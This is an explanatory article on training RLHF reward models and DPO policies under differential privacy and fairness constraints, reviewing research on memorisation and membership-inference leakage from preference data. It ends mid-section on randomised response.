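# Privacy and fairness constraints in learning reward models from human feedback

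## Reward models, differential privacy and fairness constraints: the basics

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an answer to a prompt. Developers train it on human judgements of which of two answers is better, then train a language model to give answers that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It came into wide use in the early 2020s as a way to turn a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions.

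Those judgements come from annotators, who say which answer to a user's prompt is better. Sometimes the annotator and the user are the same person. The records can expose either of them, and a model fitted to the records can serve some groups worse than others. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can depend on any one contribution to its data. Fairness constraints limit how far a model's behaviour may differ between groups. Researchers developed both for simpler models than today's assistants, so it helps to understand the training pipeline before the tools.

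### The training pipeline

The best-documented early example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built at OpenAI from the language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still describes the same three stages as the typical pipeline.

The pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. But written answers are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness, no single answer is correct. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

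In the next stage, the fine-tuned model produces several answers to a prompt and an annotator chooses the better one. This gives a preference record, which consists of the prompt, two candidate answers and a label for the one the annotator preferred. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The second answer is labelled as preferred.

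For InstructGPT, this stage used 33,000 prompts, and annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so a few minutes of one person's work can produce dozens of records. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website. OpenAI told these customers that it might train on their text, and it filtered the training prompts for personally identifiable information. The annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so preference labels are noisy even before anyone adds noise to protect privacy.

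To turn labels into scores, developers need a model of how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

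If two answers have equal rewards, the annotator is as likely to pick either. A difference of 1 gives the better answer about a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the usual notation, where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected, training minimises the average of

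$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all preference records. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing in this expression, so a score has meaning only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number. If they train only that layer, the task becomes logistic regression on the difference between the features of the two responses being compared. Much of the theory on private reward models works with this simplified case.

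Ouyang and colleagues tested how well a reward model predicts the preferences of people who did not help train it. They split their annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the annotators left out, against 72.4% on those in the training set. The drop is small, but the annotators had all come through the same hiring process. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular set of people, mostly their contractors and researchers.

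In the last stage the developers train the language model against the reward model. The model in training is the policy, $\pi_\theta$. A fixed copy from before this stage, normally the supervised fine-tuned model, is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

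The second term is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the policy can drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates, since the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

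Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each answer reweighted according to its reward. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the best policy gives the higher-reward answer about 2.7 times as often as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often at $\beta = 0.1$. When the penalty is weak, a small error in the reward model can become a large one in the policy. This matters later because privacy noise and fairness constraints both alter the reward.

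$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a language model. Developers approximate the solution, typically with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples answers, scores them and updates the policy in small steps. InstructGPT used 31,000 further prompts from users for this stage, without human labels.

### Direct preference optimisation

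Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, turns the exact solution around, so that the reward becomes an expression in the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Both answers in a preference record share a prompt, so they share $Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, and the term that nobody can compute cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone. Take the probability that the policy gives to an answer $y$, divide it by the probability that the reference policy gives to it, and let $s_\theta(y)$ be $\beta$ times the logarithm of that ratio. The loss for one record is then

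$$-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

which is the reward model's loss with $s_\theta$ in place of the score.

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger update when the policy currently ranks the pair wrongly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable to train than the two-stage route. The method also trains the policy directly on the preference records, whereas in the two-stage route the annotators' choices affect the policy only through the reward model's scores.

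### What differential privacy guarantees

Deleting names from a dataset offers weak protection, because an outsider may already know enough to work out who wrote what. Differential privacy starts from the procedure that uses the data. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one entry, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

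$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Here $M$ is a training run and its output is the trained model. At $\varepsilon = 1$, one record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from $\delta$. Suppose that without my record there is a 1% chance that the released model leads someone to a damaging conclusion about me. With my record, the chance is at most about 2.7%, plus $\delta$. The factor grows quickly with $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 8$ it is nearly 3,000, so the formal guarantee is weak.

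The pair $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. The $\delta$ term allows a small probability that the main bound fails. It must be far smaller than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records, because $\delta = 1/n$ would permit a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen record in full.

Differential privacy limits only what a person's participation reveals about them. If a large set of records shows that nurses dislike jargon, a stranger can guess that a particular nurse dislikes it. Differential privacy does not prevent this guess, because the stranger could have made it from a model trained without her data.

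The meaning of $\varepsilon$ depends on what counts as "one entry", which may be a single preference label, a whole preference record including the prompt, or everything that one person contributed. If one ranking produced 36 records, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 for each record becomes an $\varepsilon$ of 36 for the whole ranking, by the general rule for groups of entries. Vendors do not always state what they count as an entry. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that the Census Bureau and large technology companies have used differential privacy, but that a lack of standards makes it harder to adopt well. To help, NIST has written guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees, and it announced the final version in March 2025 (NIST, 2025).

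### Post-processing and composition

Differential privacy suits long pipelines because the privacy budget of the whole pipeline can be calculated from the budgets of its steps. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) relies on three rules.

Post-processing is any later use of a private output that does not use the original data again, and it does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Any event in the processed result corresponds to some event in the original output, and the definition's bound already applies to every such event. Once a reward model is private, a developer can publish it or score any number of answers with it under the same $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee.

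Sequential composition means that privacy budgets add up when the same data are used repeatedly. If fitting the reward model is $(\varepsilon_1,\delta_1)$-differentially private and training the policy on the same records is $(\varepsilon_2,\delta_2)$-differentially private, the two together are $(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2,\;\delta_1+\delta_2)$-differentially private. More careful accounting gives smaller totals, but each further use of the data still uses up some of the budget.

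Under parallel composition, the developer divides the records into separate parts and runs each procedure on its own part. Each record affects only one procedure, so the total budget is the largest of the individual budgets. However, each procedure has less data to learn from.

### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each training example, the gradient is a list of numbers showing how to change the model's parameters so as to reduce the error on that example, and training takes many small steps along the average gradient. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, made such training private with a method known as DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). One update goes as follows:

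1. Draw a random group of about $L$ examples and compute the gradient $g_i$ of each one separately.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length $C$, which gives $\bar g_i = g_i\cdot\min\!\big(1,\,C/\lVert g_i\rVert_2\big)$. With $C=1$, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise and divide by $L$:

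$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{L}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\Big)$$

4. Move the parameters a small step against $\tilde g$.

Clipping makes the privacy guarantee possible because it ensures that adding or removing one example changes the gradient sum by at most $C$, however unusual the example. Noise proportional to $C$ can therefore mask the example's presence, and the multiplier $\sigma$ determines how well. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a paper on proving that a training run applied the noise, states the update in the same form ten years later.

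A run may take thousands of steps, each of which uses some of the privacy budget, so the final $\varepsilon$ depends on how tightly one can bound the total. Abadi and colleagues considered a run of 10,000 steps, each on about 1% of the data, with $\sigma = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The best general composition theorem then available gave $\varepsilon \approx 9.34$. Their own method, the moments accountant, gave 1.26 for the same run, which lowers the worst-case factor $e^\varepsilon$ from more than 11,000 to about 3.5. The bound holds even against an adversary who knows the training procedure, sees the final parameters and may control all the other records.

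DP-SGD reduces accuracy in two ways. The noise averages out to zero but makes each step more erratic. Cho and Sun explain that when many gradients exceed the cap, clipping also turns the average step away from the right direction. They argue that this happens less often when training a reward model than when training a policy.

### Constraints and Lagrange multipliers

Privacy of this kind is a property of the training procedure, and noise enforces it. Fairness is usually a property of the trained model, and developers enforce it by constrained learning, which minimises a loss subject to a limit on some other quantity:

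$$\min_\theta \; f(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(\theta)\le\tau$$

Here $f$ might be the reward model's loss on the preference records, $g$ the gap in its behaviour between two groups, and $\tau$ the largest gap that the developer will accept. The standard technique attaches a weight to the violation, a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and solves

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; f(\theta)+\lambda\,\big(g(\theta)-\tau\big)$$

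Training alternates between a gradient step on the parameters to lower the whole expression and an update to the multiplier. The update adds a step size $\alpha$ times the violation, without letting the multiplier fall below zero: $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(g(\theta)-\tau)\big)$. Suppose the limit $\tau$ is 0.05, the measured gap $g(\theta)$ is 0.12 and $\alpha = 1$. The multiplier then rises by 0.07, which puts more weight on closing the gap in the next gradient steps. If the gap later drops to 0.03, the multiplier falls by 0.02, which shifts some weight back to accuracy.

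Many developers use a simpler method and add $g$ to the loss with a fixed weight. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is the wrong default for a requirement that is supposed to be non-negotiable. The weight sets how much $g$ counts relative to the rest of the loss, but it doesn't directly set the level of $g$ that the model ends up at. In one of their examples, a developer who wants to remove half of a network's parameters has to train it seven times to find a weight that gives roughly the right result, while a constrained method needs one run. They also argue that fixed weights weaken accountability, because a developer can lower the weight to allow a small fairness gap in exchange for accuracy and the change looks like routine tuning, whereas everyone can see when a stated limit is raised.

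They also construct a small problem in which no fixed weight gives the right answer. The multiplier method solves it, but only with a damped update rule for the multiplier, so the method is less automatic than its formula suggests. Meeting the limit on the training data also doesn't ensure that the model will meet it on new data, which is a serious concern when one of the groups is small.

By this standard, the KL penalty in the pipeline is a fixed penalty, because $\beta$ sets how much reward offsets a given amount of drift. Ramirez and colleagues do not object to using penalties for soft preferences of this kind.

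### Group fairness

Group fairness compares a model's average behaviour across groups defined by a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. Hiding the attribute from the model does not ensure fairness, because other features often predict the attribute. Researchers have therefore proposed conditions on the model's output, two of which recur in work on reward models.

Demographic parity requires that a model's average output be equal across groups. Equalised odds requires that its error rates be equal across groups. For a yes-or-no classifier, *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) writes both as equations that have to hold for every group $a$ and, in the case of equalised odds, every true outcome $y$. Let $m$ be the classifier's average output over everyone and $m_a$ its average within group $a$. Let $m_y$ and $m_{a,y}$ be the same two averages over only those cases whose correct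 answer is $y$. Then

$$\text{demographic parity:}\quad m_a=m$$

$$\text{equalised odds:}\quad m_{a,y}=m_y$$

In this form they fit straight into constrained learning, usually with a small gap $\tau$ in place of exact equality. (The literature abbreviates both demographic parity and differential privacy to "DP", which makes papers that involve both hard going.)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender can satisfy parity by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. This can happen without ill will when data on one group are scarce. Parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the true outcome is more common in one group. Equalised odds always permits the perfect predictor and penalises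 a model that is accurate only for the majority, but it relies on the recorded outcome being correct. Loan repayment is a matter of fact, whereas the "correct answer" for a reward model is an annotator's opinion. If annotators share a prejudice, a model can reproduce it with equal accuracy for everyone.

Defining the groups also takes some thought. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models with multipliers on fairness violations, and allows the group attribute to describe either the content of a prompt or the user who wrote it. One could also group records by annotator, and a model might pass the test on one grouping and fail it on another.

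### Where a constraint can enter

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, such as a game's score or a machine's measured energy use. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) write in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that the field's methods assume a given action in a given state returns a certain value. Human preferences, however, drift over time and differ between people. Learning from feedback therefore requires first estimating the reward from people's data, and a typical reward model reduces the choices of many crowdworkers to one function.

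Learning a separate reward model gives a developer more choice about where to apply privacy or fairness protections. Cho and Sun observe that in ordinary reinforcement learning, privacy noise has to go into the training of the policy, because there is no separate reward to learn. With human feedback, a developer can instead alter the labels, for instance by flipping each one with a known probability before anyone uses it (randomised response). The developer can also fit the reward model with DP-SGD or under a fairness constraint, or leave the reward model alone and constrain the policy. DPO rules out fitting the reward model this way, because it doesn't train a separate one.

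Under the composition rules of differential privacy, adding noise to both the reward model and the policy requires dividing either the privacy budget or the records between them. If only the reward model is private, its guarantee also covers the policy through post-processing, provided that policy training does not use the protected data again. This condition is easy to break because the prompts used in policy training often come from users as well.

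Fairness does not carry over so easily from the reward model to the policy. Hardt and colleagues note that if a score satisfies equalised odds, so does any decision computed from the score alone. But a policy also depends on the prompt and on the reference policy, which may have its own biases. A fair reward model can therefore still produce an unfair policy, and anyone who imposes fairness on the reward model also needs to show, by argument or measurement, that the policy's answers are fair.

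## What preference data can reveal

A preference record can expose its user and its annotator in different ways. The choice of privacy method depends on which of them needs protection and how much an outsider can recover from the trained model. Since 2024, several groups have measured this leakage directly, and their results depend heavily on how the policy was trained and how much effort the attacker makes.

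### The label, the record and the person

A preference label is a choice between two answers, but it can be sensitive. An annotator who marks one of two answers about a disputed election as more truthful reveals something about their politics. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) warned early on that research on learning from comparisons had ignored annotators' privacy. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) adds that labels can reveal someone's investment strategy or appetite for risk. Label privacy protects annotators from this kind of exposure, but it treats the prompt and both answers as public.

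Even averaged labels can reveal which group they came from. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) fine-tuned a language model on different regions' averaged answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in more than 120 societies about politics, religion and gender roles. An attacker given the model's parameters could tell, with high probability, which region a given record came from. Label privacy suits this case because the survey's questions are public and only the answers need protection.

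Label privacy does not protect a user whose prompt is the sensitive part. Cho and Sun describe a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who has had early-onset Parkinson's disease for two years and asks about switching from one named drug to another type. The prompt contains no name, but few people fit the description. The label only shows which of two cautious replies someone preferred. Record-level privacy covers the prompt, both answers and the label together, so it protects the user as well as the annotator's single judgement. Randomly flipping labels is enough for label privacy, but record-level privacy usually requires adding noise during training.

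Many people contribute far more than one record. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) uses two public datasets in which the person who wrote the prompts also chose between the answers. In PRISM, about 1,400 people contributed 57,900 preference pairs, or some 41 each. In the English part of the other dataset, Community, 770 people contributed 137,000 pairs, or about 178 each. Together, 178 choices could amount to a profile of a person, even if each one reveals little. User-level privacy therefore treats everything one person contributed as a single entry.

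A guarantee for single records does extend to a person with several, but it weakens very quickly. As with the ranking that produced 36 records, $\varepsilon$ is multiplied by the number of records $k$, and $\delta$ grows even faster. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, state that it becomes

$$k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the factor $e^{k\varepsilon}$ is about 22,000 for a person with ten records, and the second term grows to 0.08. For the average contributor to PRISM, the second term is far above 1, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

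### Whether the model repeats its training data

The most obvious leak occurs when a model outputs a training example. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens in code-completion models at each stage of the pipeline. They split each example into a prompt and a target, and had the model continue the prompt by always picking the most probable next token. They then counted the single-character edits needed to turn the continuation into the target and divided by the length of the longer string. They counted a result of 0.1 or less as a near copy.

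A model can produce a near copy of a training example without having memorised it, since any competent model will close an open bracket correctly. So Pappu and colleagues counted an example as memorised only if a control model that had not trained on the data failed to produce the same near copy. This is a form of counterfactual memorisation, which compares a model that saw an example with one that did not.

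They used 6,554 synthetic Python programs as test data. In about 1,500 of these, they planted invented file paths that looked like personal information, such as a research folder belonging to "MeganCollins", and labelled the programs as good. The reward model learned to score these programs highly, which gave the policy an incentive to produce the paths. This test should therefore have shown private text passing from the reward model to the policy, if that can happen.

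Pappu and colleagues found that a policy memorised almost none of the programs used to train its reward model. A model fine-tuned directly on the programs memorised 17.6% of the ordinary examples and reproduced the planted paths in 50% of its completions. When the same programs were used to train the reward model, and only their prompts were used to train the policy, the figures were 0.9% and 0%. The policy still did not reproduce the paths under a much weaker KL penalty. Pappu and colleagues attribute this to how little information a reward carries. The policy receives one number for each answer it writes, not the text that shaped that number.

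Training policies directly on the preference data with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a close relative of DPO, led to much more memorisation of the ordinary examples than training with a reward model. A model with 2 billion parameters memorised 18.2% of them and one with 7 billion memorised 19.5%, about twenty times the rate with a reward model. The comparison is imperfect because the IPO runs used Gemma models and the main reward-model runs used Gemini Nano-1. The IPO models memorised only 0.6% of the examples with planted paths, so the big difference is confined to the ordinary code.

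Reinforcement learning did not reliably remove what the model had memorised. Of 319 ordinary examples memorised during supervised fine-tuning, between 43% and 47% stayed memorised after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model reproduced the planted paths in 54.8% of completions. After reinforcement learning, this rate was unchanged under the strongest KL penalty but fell to 12.6% under the weakest. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, so it also preserves what the reference policy had memorised.

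Later work found that reinforcement learning can make models more likely to leak personal data they have already memorised. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) trained three models, with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, on a factual task that contained no personal information. After this training, memorised email addresses from the Enron corpus were easier to extract. The models never produced decoy addresses absent from their training data, so they were recalling real addresses rather than guessing. A developer could easily miss the effect because the models' reasoning and refusals stayed largely the same. The evidence covers only one corpus and one kind of personal data, and the rewards came from a factual objective rather than human preferences.

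### Whether an attacker can tell that a record was used

A model can leak private information without repeating any of its training data. If a hospital trains an assistant on feedback from its patients, anyone who learns that a person's record is in the dataset also learns that the person was a patient. Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a given record was in the training set. The attacker computes a score for each candidate record, and researchers usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen record from outside the training set. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

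Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed such an attack for preference data and called it PREMIA. The attacker needs to see the probabilities that the policy gives to answers, and needs a copy of the reference policy or something close to it. The score for a whole preference record is

$$\Delta\rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

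If training doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the score is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$. If training changed neither probability, the score is 0. Feng and colleagues ran the attack on policies trained by DPO and by PPO with a reward model, using questions from Stack Exchange and film reviews from IMDB. The table gives the AUROC for whole records.

| Model and data | DPO | PPO |
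|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Stack Exchange | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2, Stack Exchange | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B, IMDB | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2, IMDB | 0.77 | 0.55 |

On Stack Exchange, the attack identifies DPO's training records very well but does little better than chance against PPO. It works better with the whole record than with the chosen answer alone, which gives an AUROC of 0.80 for Mistral-7B under DPO. The attacker also doesn't need the exact reference policy. When a different-sized model from the same family replaced it, the AUROC on Stack Exchange was still 0.86 to 0.88 for two other models trained with DPO.

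The IMDB task is to write positive reviews, which is easy for a large model. Mistral-7B could tell chosen from rejected answers with over 90% accuracy after training on a fifth of the data. It had little need to memorise individual pairs, so there was little for the attack to find. Leakage from DPO therefore depends on how hard the task is for the model, and larger models do not always leak more.

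The difference between DPO and PPO makes sense, since only DPO trains the policy on the recorded answers. Feng and colleagues also prove that DPO should be at least as vulnerable as PPO, but the proof leaves out the KL penalty and relies on a restrictive assumption about the best possible attack, so I would put more weight on the experiments.

An attacker who already has the prompt and both answers may want only the label. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) tests whether such an attacker can infer it by comparing how strongly the trained policy favours one answer with how strongly an earlier model that had not seen any labels did. Raw accuracy would be misleading because anyone can guess that most people prefer a polite, correct answer to a rude, wrong one, so the paper also measures how much training adds to the attacker's success. Its attack is a sanity check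 and does not represent a worst-case adversary.

### How far a reward model protects the data

These experiments suggest that a reward model is a partial safeguard. Pappu and colleagues seem too confident when they suggest that developers could use sensitive data in reward modelling because the risk is low.

PREMIA's score is very close to the quantity that DPO increases during training, so it is much better suited to attacking DPO than PPO. A near-chance result against PPO may therefore partly reflect a poorly suited attack. Something similar happened with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, rather than a reward model, checks each answer, for instance to a maths problem. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) found that membership leaves a far stronger trace after supervised fine-tuning than after this kind of training. The reward never refers to the reference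 solution, so attacks based on the solution's probability have little signal to use.

In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used changes in a model's behaviour to detect whether a prompt was in its training data. They sampled many answers to each prompt before and after training, then compared how often the answers were correct and how far they had shifted. The method reached an AUROC of around 0.8, but it worked less well on prompts the original model could already solve, because training had changed the model's behaviour little on those prompts. It needs a program that can check answers, so it does not transfer directly to human preferences. A published reward model might replace that program, though they did not test this.

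Estimates of how much training data a model reveals also depend on how copying is measured. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave models only the markers that open a user's turn in a conversation and let them continue. Developers introduce these markers only in the later stages of training, so the models tend to produce text like the data from those stages. OLMo 2 generated a multiple-choice maths question with the same wording and correct answer as a training example, but with four different wrong options. The two were about 70% similar by edit distance, below the usual 90% threshold. Barbero and colleagues instead compared the texts' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and scored the match at 0.986 out of 1. They estimate that string matching undercounts the extractable data at least tenfold.

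Pappu and colleagues' 0.9% comes from string matching with the equivalent threshold, so it could be too low. Unlike them, Barbero and colleagues had no control model, so some of their matches may come from similar text elsewhere in the training data. The extraction experiments also used supervised examples and maths problems rather than preference records. They do show that PPO can leave training prompts in a model, since one trained with PPO on maths problems repeated some of them verbatim, and the probability of some prompts rose from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. Barbero and colleagues found this surprising because PPO does not explicitly train a model to reproduce its prompts, and they could not identify the mechanism. Pappu and colleagues had found that fewer than 0.5% of prompts were memorised after 70 passes.

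The policy receives users' prompts directly during training, so a reward model does not protect them. The attack needs control over the conversation markers, which users of closed models do not normally have.

The reward model itself is also a product that someone may publish, share or steal. Verhoeven and colleagues asked what reward models memorise, using the same counterfactual idea in a different form, since a reward model outputs a number and cannot recite text. They trained a reward model with about a billion parameters on 25 random subsets of each dataset, arranged so that every person's records were in 20 subsets and missing from 5. For each record they took the average probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

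$$\text{memorisation}=\underbrace{\bar p(y_w\succ y_l)}_{\text{record in training}}-\underbrace{\bar p(y_w\succ y_l)}_{\text{record held out}}$$

If the probability is 0.9 with the record in training and 0.4 without it, memorisation is 0.5. The probability was high in both cases for most records, so strong memorisation was rare. The models mainly memorised records in which the person had a strong preference and records that were exceptions to rules of thumb, such as a short answer that beat a long one. They also picked up incidental details of how the datasets were built, including which language model had written an answer.

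In Community, the reward models did much worse on held-out records from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second recruitment wave aimed at less educated participants. Their English proficiency and topics did not differ from everyone else's, so the models had apparently learned something else about them from their prompts and choices. Membership inference exploits the difference between a model's performance on seen and unseen records, so such a group would plausibly be easier to detect than the average contributor. Verhoeven and colleagues did not test this with an attack. Their estimates are also noisy, with only five held-out runs per record, and the features they studied explain just over a third of the variation in memorisation.

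Some systems use best-of-N, which samples N answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest, so there is no policy training between the reward model and the user. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) designs selection rules for this setting that protect the reward model's training data with a formal guarantee.

A failed attack does not prove that a model is private, since a different attack might succeed. Zhao and colleagues note that attacks and audits can therefore put a lower bound on leakage but never an upper bound. The published rates are also averages over thousands of records, so they can hide a higher risk for particular records. Even if the average rate is 0.9%, the prompt from the engineer with Parkinson's disease may be among the few that a model retains, because it is unusual. Differential privacy bounds the risk for every record.

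### Adding privacy examples to the training data

Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, tried a simpler remedy that leaves the training algorithm unchanged. They invented 100 private identifiers and wrote preference pairs in which the rejected answer disclosed an identifier and the chosen answer did not. They made three mixtures by adding 269, 538 or 1,076 of these pairs to ordinary DPO data, which consisted of 500 pairs about helpfulness and 500 about harmlessness. They trained a model with 270 million parameters and one with 2 billion, for 100 steps each.

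The memorisation test gave the model the start of each identifier and measured the average log-probability per token of the rest. In the larger model, this fell from −7.3 without privacy pairs to −31.9 with the most privacy pairs. The drop isn't evidence of forgetting, because the baseline model had never seen the identifiers. The other models had trained on pairs with those same identifiers in the rejected answers, and DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers relative to chosen ones. The result shows that the models learned to avoid these particular strings, but not that they would protect a real user's details. An unusually low probability can also hint that an answer was in the training data, and the single-answer version of PREMIA treats a sharp drop in a rejected answer's probability as a sign of membership.

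Yang and colleagues also ran an adapted version of PREMIA on the larger model. Overall, the AUROC fell from 0.80 to between 0.60 and 0.63, but the breakdown by type of record is less encouraging:

| Privacy pairs added | Helpfulness records | Harmlessness records | Privacy records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.80 | none |
| 269 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 538 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 1,076 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

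Ordinary records were as exposed as before in the mixture with the most privacy pairs. The overall figure probably improved in part because the test now included synthetic records, on which the attack does no better than chance. Mixtures with fewer privacy pairs lowered the AUROC for ordinary records, but each test used at most 55 training records of a given type, and there were only three runs. Adding pairs also enlarged the data pool while the number of training steps stayed fixed, so a given ordinary record was less likely to appear repeatedly during training. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with a constant pool size. They present the method as a way to study trade-offs, without a formal privacy guarantee.

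## Hiding each judgement by randomising it

Deliberately making some of the labels wrong can give a formal privacy guarantee. The method, randomised response, comes from survey research, where Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 to get honest answers to questions that people tend to dodge. A private random draw decides whether each respondent gives the true answer or its opposite, so no single answer proves anything about the person who gave it. The researcher can still estimate the average because they know how often the draw reverses an answer.

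### Flipping labels at a known rate

A preference label has only two possible values. Randomised response keeps it with probability

$$p=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and flips it otherwise. A randomised label in favour of the first answer is then $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely if the annotator preferred the first answer as if the annotator preferred the second. This is exactly the ratio that differential privacy allows, with $\delta = 0$. An outsider who starts with even odds can become at most 73% confident of the annotator's choice at $\varepsilon = 1$, and at most 62% confident at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Jiang and colleagues prove in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that this limit holds however the outsider analyses the trained model.

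Each label needs to be randomised only once. Everything the developer does with the randomised labels afterwards is post-processing, so they can fit several reward models to those labels, or pass over them many times, without weakening the privacy guarantee.

At $\varepsilon = 1$ the method flips 27% of labels. InstructGPT's annotators happened to disagree with one another about as often, but the flips come on top of any such disagreement.

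### Correcting the loss

A learner that treats the flipped labels as genuine gets the wrong answer, however much data it has. Suppose a fraction $q$ of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. The fraction of randomised labels that favour A is

$$\tilde q=(2p-1)\,q+(1-p)$$

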